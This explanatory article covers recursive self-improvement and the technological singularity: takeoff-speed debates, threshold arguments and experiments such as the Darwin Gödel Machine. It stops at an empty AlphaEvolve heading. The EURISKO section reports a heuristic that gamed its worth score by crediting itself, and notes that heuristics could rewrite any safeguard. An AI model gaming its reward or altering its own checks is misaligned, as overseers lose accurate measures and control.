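# Recursive self-improvement as a precondition for the technological singularity, and the case that its prerequisites are far off

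## What do recursive self-improvement and the singularity mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build even better AI. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to predict or direct. The best-known argument for a singularity is that once machines are good enough at designing machines, RSI will make each generation more capable than the last, and the people who began the process will lose control of it. Writers on the subject call this escalation an intelligence explosion. For most of its sixty-odd years, the argument interested mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few AI researchers. By 2026, AI companies were handing a growing part of their own research and engineering to AI systems, and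 these terms had spread to company reports and the news, where people use them loosely.

### The history of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He spent a single sentence on the step from a machine that designs better machines to an explosion, and much of the later dispute is about whether that step holds. He was more tentative about the engineering, guessing that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly what today's AI systems are.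 He declined to guess what principles the machines would use once they took over the design work.

Good's definition requires a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set a lower requirement in a September 1966 passage, which appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky thought that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a crude understanding of how it solved problems and the ability to tell when a change had made it better. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of 1966 fell short because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once a program overcame that limit, Minsky expected a "rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

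Neither man spoke of a singularity in these passages. The word became attached to the idea largely through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam about the accelerating pace of technology, though he suspected that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the essential event to be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might happen in four ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so as a whole, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Whichever came first, the result would be "a point where our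 models must be discarded". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future when they tried to set stories beyond that point.

The name for the process came later still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term RSI, and perhaps inventing it, in writings of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used another of his terms, "seed AI", for an AI designed to understand itself and improve itself recursively. He had coined that term by November 1999, when he defended his claim to it in a mailing-list exchange. There he gave a more concrete definition, in which a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence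 to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure by nanotechnology. According to *Seed AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong, such a program begins with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting.

In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished a slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to pass beyond human level, from a hard takeoff, which takes weeks or hours. He thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely. "Takeoff speed" has since become the usual term for how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

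### Three claims under one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky separated three of them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Good's claim is that a technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself, because intelligence is the source of technology. In the strong form of this claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction causes more than one other to split.

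Vinge claims that nobody can foresee what a mind much better than any human mind will do. The same reasoning applies to chess, where a person has to play at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological change accelerates because each advance helps produce the next, though people expect it to continue at the pace they have known. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, there were more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 before them. The trends Kurzweil uses include Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, according to LessWrong. He extends these trends to predict a singularity in 2045.

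These claims support one another in their weak forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thinks nobody can describe such a world. It also contradicts Good, because machines that design machines would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

Only Good's claim depends on self-improvement. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals, but his barrier to prediction would remain even if they never did, and even if they were enhanced humans with no AI involved. Kurzweil's trends involve a more diffuse feedback, in which better tools across the economy help people make better tools, and these trends could in principle continue with human engineers doing all the design. Decades of steady progress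 in chips are therefore weak evidence that an AI can build a better AI, and a proof that AI cannot improve itself would leave Vinge's other routes open.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense, as a feature of an equation. The curve for AI capability rises towards a vertical line, passing every finite level before a definite date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anybody working on such equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. A growing population follows an exponential curve closely until it runs short of food, and the equations for an intelligence explosion would likewise stop fitting before the date they give. They could still describe a very large rise in capability before that point.

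### How companies build an AI model

Minsky and Yudkowsky wrote about a program that understands how it works and rewrites itself accordingly. Current AI systems are harder to rewrite this way because nobody writes their abilities down as instructions. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, computers feed the network huge amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Later stages of training set the model tasks, such as programming problems, and adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. The result is a file of weights that the company can copy and run as often as its computers allow.

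A training run requires a lot of other work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor the run. Researchers decide which experiments to do, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In most experiments, a team trains a small model with some change to the method or the data, checks whether it does better than one without the change, and keeps the changes that seem likely to help at full size. When Anthropic published the essay in June 2026, Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at choosing goals.

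All of this uses computing power, or compute, which can be divided into three kinds. Training compute is used for the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas before that run. Inference compute is used to run models once they exist. An AI that designs its own successor would need all three: inference compute to think, experimental compute to test its ideas, and training compute to build the successor.

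A company can get a better model by using more training compute or by using the same amount better. Researchers track the second kind of progress as algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2. On average, the training time halved about every nine months. They note that a fuller measure would also account for what models can do with their training, and for some improvements working better at one scale than at another.

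"Improving itself" could mean at least three things. The most modest is editing the software around a model, which includes its standing instructions, the tools it can call, and the program that splits a long job into steps and checks the results. An AI agent can make and test such changes quickly and cheaply, but the weights don't change, so the underlying model is no more capable than before. A model could also help to change its own weights, for instance by writing practice problems, grading attempts at them, and launching a further round of training on the results. The most ambitious is designing and training a successor with a new architecture and new data. This is the slowest and most expensive of the three, and the closest to what Good had in mind.

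The "self" in recursive self-improvement is also hard to define. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, observed that if each generation replaces most of the previous one's code, it is unclear what self is being improved. He suggested thinking instead of a system that tries to create a different system better at achieving the same goals.

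The loop can also extend beyond software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, adds a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI helps to make more of them. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

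### Three senses of recursive self-improvement

Writers disagree about how much of this has to happen before the term RSI applies. Ord uses it most broadly, for everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. His definition covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains explode, speed up progress modestly or fizzle out. RSI in this sense is already some years old. Ord's early examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

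Yampolskiy uses the term more narrowly, for an accelerating loop in which a system gets better at improving itself. Inventing a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more of the type it already has would not, because that leaves the system no more skilled at improving itself. He also describes true RSI as free of diminishing returns, which makes a point that critics dispute part of the definition. He counts human computer scientists using ever better software tools to make better AI as only indirect RSI, because the scientists themselves don't change. In 2015, he knew of no working example of direct RSI.

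Anthropic's essay, by Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They wrote that AI had not reached that stage and that reaching it was not inevitable. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing early signs of. Whether RSI has begun could therefore depend on which definition is used. The Axios article also reported Clark's forecast, which concerns only the strictest sense of the term, that the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 is above 60 per cent.

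Ord's inclusive sense is useful because it settles nothing in advance, but it doesn't name the stronger possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, give names to four.

- A *feedback loop* exists whenever the outputs of a system return to it later as inputs. Most technologies have one. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and AI has had feedback loops for a long time.
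- *R&D automatability* arrives when AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people in research, whether because of regulation or because they are slow to change.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute.
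- An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict usage, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord and most others use the phrase for any rapid escalation that the loop drives.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the last two. Suppose a company's staff and compute stay fixed while its AI's capability keeps doubling. If every doubling takes twelve months, growth is exponential, which is fast but not accelerating. If the doublings take twelve months, then ten, then eight, the acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as the intervals keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within two years, which is an explosion in the strict sense.

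None of these guarantees the next. Even if AI automated the work of every researcher, progress could slow because each new idea might be harder to discover than the last. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, humans and AI improve algorithms together, and progress can speed up while the number of humans stays the same. Good inferred an explosion directly from a machine that can do the design work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that inference fails if returns to research diminish fast enough or the loop runs short of something AI cannot supply.

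## Why would an intelligence explosion need a threshold ability first?

Engineers have used programs to improve other programs for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects one has to explain why it hasn't happened yet and what would change. The usual answer is that self-improvement accelerates only above a certain level of ability and stalls below it. Von Neumann came to this idea while studying machines that build other machines. In a passage from 1966 that Yampolskiy quotes, he described a "critical size" of complexity below which the process degenerates, and above which machines can build successors more complex than themselves and the process can become explosive. Minsky also wrote of a threshold that year, but admitted it was hard to say how close it was.

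### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for a precondition looks like this:

1. An intelligence explosion needs a system that can improve systems like itself.
2. The process keeps going only if each gain makes the system enough better at finding the next one.
3. Below some level of ability, that condition fails and the gains die out.
4. An explosion therefore has to wait until a system reaches that level.

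Premise 1 is true by definition if "intelligence explosion" means an escalation that this loop drives. If the term covers every kind of runaway growth, the premise is empirical and doubtful. Premise 2 is mainly arithmetic, though how much better is "enough" depends on facts about research. Premise 3 is entirely empirical. Someone could reject it by holding that even weak systems can build on their gains indefinitely, or that gains die out at every level, in which case there would be no threshold and no explosion.

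The four steps don't establish how high the threshold is. Someone could accept all of them and think that AI passed the threshold last year, or that it never will. A critic who uses the argument to show that the singularity is distant needs a separate argument that the threshold is high.

Yampolskiy gives an example of self-improvement in which the gains shrink and then stop. An optimising compiler rewrites programs to make them run faster, and an engineer can run one on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent faster and the second another 3 per cent. After a few more passes the gains stop, at a total of about 24 per cent. The compiler now runs faster, but it still applies only the optimisations it started with.

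### The comparison with a nuclear pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how a process can switch from dying out to sustaining itself. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 as a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. Whether the reaction continues depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.5, 100 neutrons lead to 50, those lead to 25, and the reaction soon stops. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

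Each layer of uranium raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team held the reaction down with rods that absorb neutrons, then drew one out in small steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last, k was only 1.0006, but the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

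For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. Engineers could build an AI as able as von Neumann and find it hardly mattered, because the easy discoveries had already been made and a million such AIs would achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the AI can quickly use its gains to improve itself further.

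Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each step towards the human brain. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

When k is below 1, each neutron in the pile leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself, or ten if k is 0.9 and a hundred if k is 0.99. In the same way, AI could multiply the value of each research advance many times over and still be below the threshold. A company that finds AI very useful in its research could therefore be above or below it.

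The speed of a chain reaction depends as much on delay as on k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, from the breakdown of other atoms. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the equivalent of a late neutron might be an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's explosive case requires an AI that can make large gains without such delays.

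Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and an AI does differ from a uranium pile. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate k in advance, and Yudkowsky thought nobody understood AI nearly that well. Unlike uranium bricks, which can't push an absorbing rod back out, an AI may look for a way around an obstacle. The reaction in a pile with a constant k also grows at a constant exponential rate, so for an AI's growth rate to keep rising, k would have to rise, or the delays shrink, as the AI improved.

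### Where the line might lie

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, proposed a condition on how people build the AI. He divided the path into three stages: AI at human level, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence. He argued that getting from the first stage to the second requires people to have built human-level AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably were extendible. Companies build today's models by machine learning and have improved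 the method repeatedly, so this condition looks like the easiest to meet.

Chalmers also noted that an intelligence explosion need not start at human level. It needs what he called a self-amplifying capacity, one that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that capacity. Programming skill might be an example. Other abilities would then increase only to the extent that they correlate with this capacity, which Chalmers found more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. An AI could therefore cross the threshold while still being worse than people at many things. He was less sure that any system below human level has such a capacity, since humans are the clearest example of a system that might.

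In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the threshold at what he called crossover, the point where an AI, rather than people, begins to do most of the work of improving it. He set the rate at which intelligence grows equal to the effort going into improvement ("optimisation power") divided by how strongly the system resists it ("recalcitrance").

Suppose a laboratory's researchers contribute 100 units of effort and its AI contributes 20. Doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 120 to 140, so progress speeds up by about a sixth if recalcitrance stays the same. When the AI contributes 500 units, doubling that raises the total from 600 to 1,100, and the speed of progress almost doubles. Crossover is therefore where gains in the AI begin to be the main influence on the pace of progress. It differs from k = 1 because a laboratory could pass crossover and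 still slow down if recalcitrance rose faster than effort.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on LessWrong, Bostrom argued that human-level AI would probably reach crossover within minutes to years. It would then take minutes to years more to become superintelligent, as long as recalcitrance did not grow much on the way. His most controversial assumption, according to the post, was that before crossover, either growth would already be explosive or crossover would be close. The post also finds the case for low recalcitrance weak. That case relied partly on "overhangs", stocks of hardware and written material that a new AI could quickly use. These offer one-off gains that AI developers had probably already used up.

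In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) used "universality" for the hypothetical level at which a program can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers dismissed the idea as the "bootstrap fallacy", because for fifty years every program designed to learn indefinitely had stalled. Hall replied that their evidence came from brains and programs below that level, so it could not show what happens above it. He pointed out that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it.

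Hall's best evidence for a threshold was the scientific community, which seems able to learn without limit, although each scientist cannot. He suspected that the average person falls slightly below the threshold. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might begin runaway self-improvement. He concluded that an explosion would need a community of AIs, each as good as a research scientist.

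Hall quantified this two years later in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He assumed that 30,000 people were working to improve AI, and that together they improved it as fast as Moore's law improved chips. One person's share of that progress is about 0.002 per cent a year. A single human-level AI that worked only on itself would improve at the same rate and take roughly 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall suggested that it would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on better hardware and software. The result held even if he had overestimated the number of researchers a hundredfold.

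Hall then imagined replacing the 30,000 researchers with 30,000 copies of an AI as good as they were, and spending their salaries on servers to run the copies. The copies would start at the researchers' pace, but within a decade cheaper hardware and better software would make them equivalent to about five billion humans. He considered that an upper limit, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns would slow the process. Each AI is as able in this case as in the case of the accountant, and only the number of AIs differs, so the threshold may depend more on how many there are than on how able each one is.

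Some of Hall's other reasons for expecting a slow start look weaker now. In 2007 he thought that running one human-level AI would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Companies now run many copies of a model at once, and programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI learned to do well. His arithmetic doesn't depend on either prediction, but it is a much weaker argument against an explosion when many copies can run at once.

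Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, put the threshold at the point where an AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers who developed it to that point. This compares the AI with a team, as Hall's arithmetic suggests one should. Yudkowsky thought the threshold might be lower. He called Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient but "far more than necessary", since natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, through trial and error across enormous numbers of organisms. An AI might make cruder improvements than a computer scientist but far more of them, and use each one to look for the next.

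He guessed that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than many sped-up copies of von Neumann, though he conceded that he was guessing mostly from ignorance. He also took seriously the possibility that an AI contributes almost nothing until it can do real computer science, just as a mouse would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. In that case, people would have to develop AI to that level themselves.

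The table compares four abilities that could serve as the threshold.

| Ability | What it would allow | What it would not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Can edit its own code | Speed-ups and repairs that an automatic test can check | Lasting progress, if the system can't tell which changes make it better at improving itself, or if further gains need new weights |
| Matches a good programmer | Faster engineering, and more experiments for each researcher | A loop that runs without people, who still choose the experiments and interpret the results |
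| Matches a good AI researcher | A large increase in research effort, if the company can run many copies | Much progress from one copy working alone, or from many copies without the compute to test their ideas |
| Can replace the whole research staff | Research that continues with no human labour, past Bostrom's crossover | Guaranteed acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find and chips may stay scarce |

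The abilities need not arrive in this order, and an AI may reach one of them only in part.

### Could growth explode without self-modification?

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which requires no change to the AI's design. The idea goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose chip designers double computer speed with every two years of work, and human-level AIs then take over the designing. Each doubling also speeds up the AIs, so the next one takes half as long, and speed would be infinite after four years if physics allowed it. These AIs never become more intelligent, but they must be able to design chips, and somebody must manufacture the chips as quickly as the AIs design them.

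Growth could also speed up without any research by AI. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, models an economy in which machines gradually take over human jobs. At first they do only the few jobs where computers have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because machines make the remaining workers more productive. Later they replace workers in most jobs, and wages can fall. The model is "exogenous", meaning that technology improves at a fixed rate that the machines' work does not affect. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson still concluded that the world economy would double on the order of every few months. Once computers can do skilled work, a growing economy can build new workers instead of waiting for people to have and raise children.

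Current trends can take AI a long way without recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5, higher spending for 2.5 and better algorithms for 3. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. None of these trends requires an AI to design its successor, although the paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that recursive improvement could push growth beyond an exponential.

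An AI may not need to cross any threshold by itself if it works with people. Human researchers were improving AI long before AI could help them, so AI that joins their work adds to a process already under way. Genewein and colleagues think one such loop is plausibly running already, in which AI selects or writes better training data for the next model. If a company's staff and computers count as part of the system, the company could pass k = 1 while its AI still couldn't do the research alone.

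Premise 1 therefore holds only in a loose sense. Neither fast growth nor a feedback loop requires a program that rewrites itself. But chips that speed up their own designers, an economy staffed by machines, and a laboratory of people and AI all depend on AI reaching some level of ability, which differs from case to case. Hanson's economy needs machines that can do most jobs, which in some ways requires more ability than doing only AI research.

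### Is the ability enough?

Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. A machine more intelligent than any human can design a better machine than any human can. Since humans designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and the new machine can do the same. This leads to a series of ever better machines, but the argument doesn't establish how much better each one is.

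Chalmers filled the gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever machines become more intelligent, they also become better at designing intelligent machines, and by a proportionate amount. He considered this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. For example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Each machine could then design a better one, as Good required, but even an endless series of these gains would total only about 21 per cent over the first machine. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

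Hall raised a related problem. If people can build an AI equal to a human, that AI can presumably build another equal to itself, but it does not follow that people or the AI can build something better. The von Neumann in Yudkowsky's fizzle is a similar case, an AI with great talent but very little left that talent can achieve.

Even if the proportionality thesis holds, Chalmers allows that "defeaters" could prevent an intelligence explosion, such as a war, a decision not to build the next machine, or deliberate intervention. Hall complained to Foresight Institute readers that many scenarios of an overnight takeoff are circular, because the AI seems to need superhuman abilities before it can begin to acquire them. Yampolskiy records the same objection as a kind of "Catch 22". It has force against a lone program that starts weak and overtakes the whole field, but much less against a large workforce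 of AIs that people have already brought up to human level.

### A line or a slope

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one AI could cross such a threshold and leave everyone else behind. Hanson pointed out that companies make tools that people use to improve other tools, often in a loop, so this kind of feedback has long been an ordinary part of the economy. If k has been around 1 for centuries, adding AI might raise it a little without taking any particular system over a threshold. He also doubted that any single insight could make a mind better at everything. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong collection, quotes his comparison of minds with cities, which have so many interdependent parts that they "best improve gradually". It also includes the reply that an AI could quickly make dozens or thousands of separate improvements without any single great insight.

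Yudkowsky thought much of the disagreement was about whether improvements spread. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge that others already had. The ancestors of humans kept extending their lead over chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to the other species. If AI projects share their discoveries, they may all pass the threshold at about the same time. If they keep secrets, or their systems differ too much to exchange parts, the first project to pass it might keep extending its lead. Yudkowsky expected this second outcome, but the progress of open-source chess programs had made him take Hanson's view more seriously.

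Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Developers want useful systems, so they will use even a weak version of a valuable ability as soon as they can get one. AI that is mediocre at research would therefore speed up research, and the world would change a great deal before the excellent version arrived. He didn't think the leap from chimpanzees to humans counted against this, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

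This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would do nothing remarkable until its intelligence explodes. It is weaker as an argument that the change will be slow. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. His "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, is also quick by ordinary standards.

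Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month or even an hour. He returned to the analogy of the nuclear pile, where a small difference in the multiplication factor, k, can change the outcome. At 0.999, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction stops, while at 1.001 the reaction can go on growing. But the example also supports Christiano, because at 1.001 the reaction takes about 700 generations to double. If one pass around the AI loop took a month, doubling would take 58 years. If it took an hour, doubling would take 29 days. Crossing k = 1 is therefore abrupt in practice only if the passes are short or k soon climbs well above 1.

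The slope could therefore be continuous and still very steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

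## What have programs that modify themselves achieved?

Programs that change parts of themselves have existed since around 1980. Minsky required that such a program be able to tell when a change has made it better. This requirement has been hard to meet, and the systems people have built differ mainly in who or what judges a change.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His earlier program, AM, had used a few hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, to explore elementary mathematics. It reached ideas such as prime numbers and then produced less and less of interest. Lenat blamed its fixed heuristics, which suited the ideas it started with better than the ones it had reached. In EURISKO he stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so heuristics could change one another and create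 new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it helped produce a valuable result, and the program spent more time on those with the highest worth.

EURISKO is best known for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat won in 1981 with a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He had reviewed the program's results by hand between runs and discarded poor designs, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

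One of the first heuristics EURISKO created quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced something valuable. The heuristics could alter any of the program's code, including any safeguard he added, so he eventually put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

EURISKO eventually stopped making discoveries, as AM had. Lenat concluded that it lacked common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode that knowledge by hand. He and the computer scientist John Seely Brown also worked out why AM had done well at first. Its concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful mathematical concept. Heuristics written the same way usually stopped working after such changes, so Lenat had to break each one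 into many small labelled parts. Much of AM's early success therefore came from a notation that happened to suit mathematics.

### Proving that a change will help

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would never make a harmful change to itself if its assumptions were true. His Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would achieve more of the goal, on average, than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any of its code this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

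Such proofs are possible for some changes, such as a new sorting routine that gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. But most useful changes to an AI system depend on facts that nobody can state as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool might confuse a model that learned to work with a different one, even though it seems bound to help. A proof that it helps would have to cover the behaviour of billions of weights on tasks nobody has seen yet. The machine also faces a limit in principle, which gave it its name. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine might never be able to make some good rewrites. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a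 version of the idea became feasible only with agents built on large language models.

### Testing changes instead

Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof and used a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. It began with one deliberately simple agent that could run commands and edit files. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

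1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scorers with few working offspring are the most likely choices, but weak agents also have a chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The DGM tries the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140.
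5. Every agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 per cent to 30.7 per cent. The agent gained practical abilities, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole, replacing a single passage, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

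The experiment also tested how much of this was due to *self*-improvement. In one comparison, the original agent made every modification, instead of the improved agents. In another, the DGM kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent. In a third, it always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the full results above.

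| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points came without recursion. The other 11 are the best evidence that the gains built on one another. Better agents were also better at making modifications. About 51 per cent of the full DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with about 33 per cent when the original agent made the changes. But each version got the same number of rounds, not the same budget. The full DGM cost more than twice as much to run, so an ordinary search with another $12,000 might have closed some of the gap.

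The DGM was also catching up with agents that people had already designed. One of these, OpenHands, used the same language model and scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have gone further. The improved software also helped some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from the starting agent's 19 per cent to 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, however, the agent that the DGM had developed for that benchmark raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

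The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a system could one day rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive.

Later systems relaxed some of the other restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* discusses Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. All three modify the software around a model, which is the most modest kind of self-improvement.

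### AlphaEvolve

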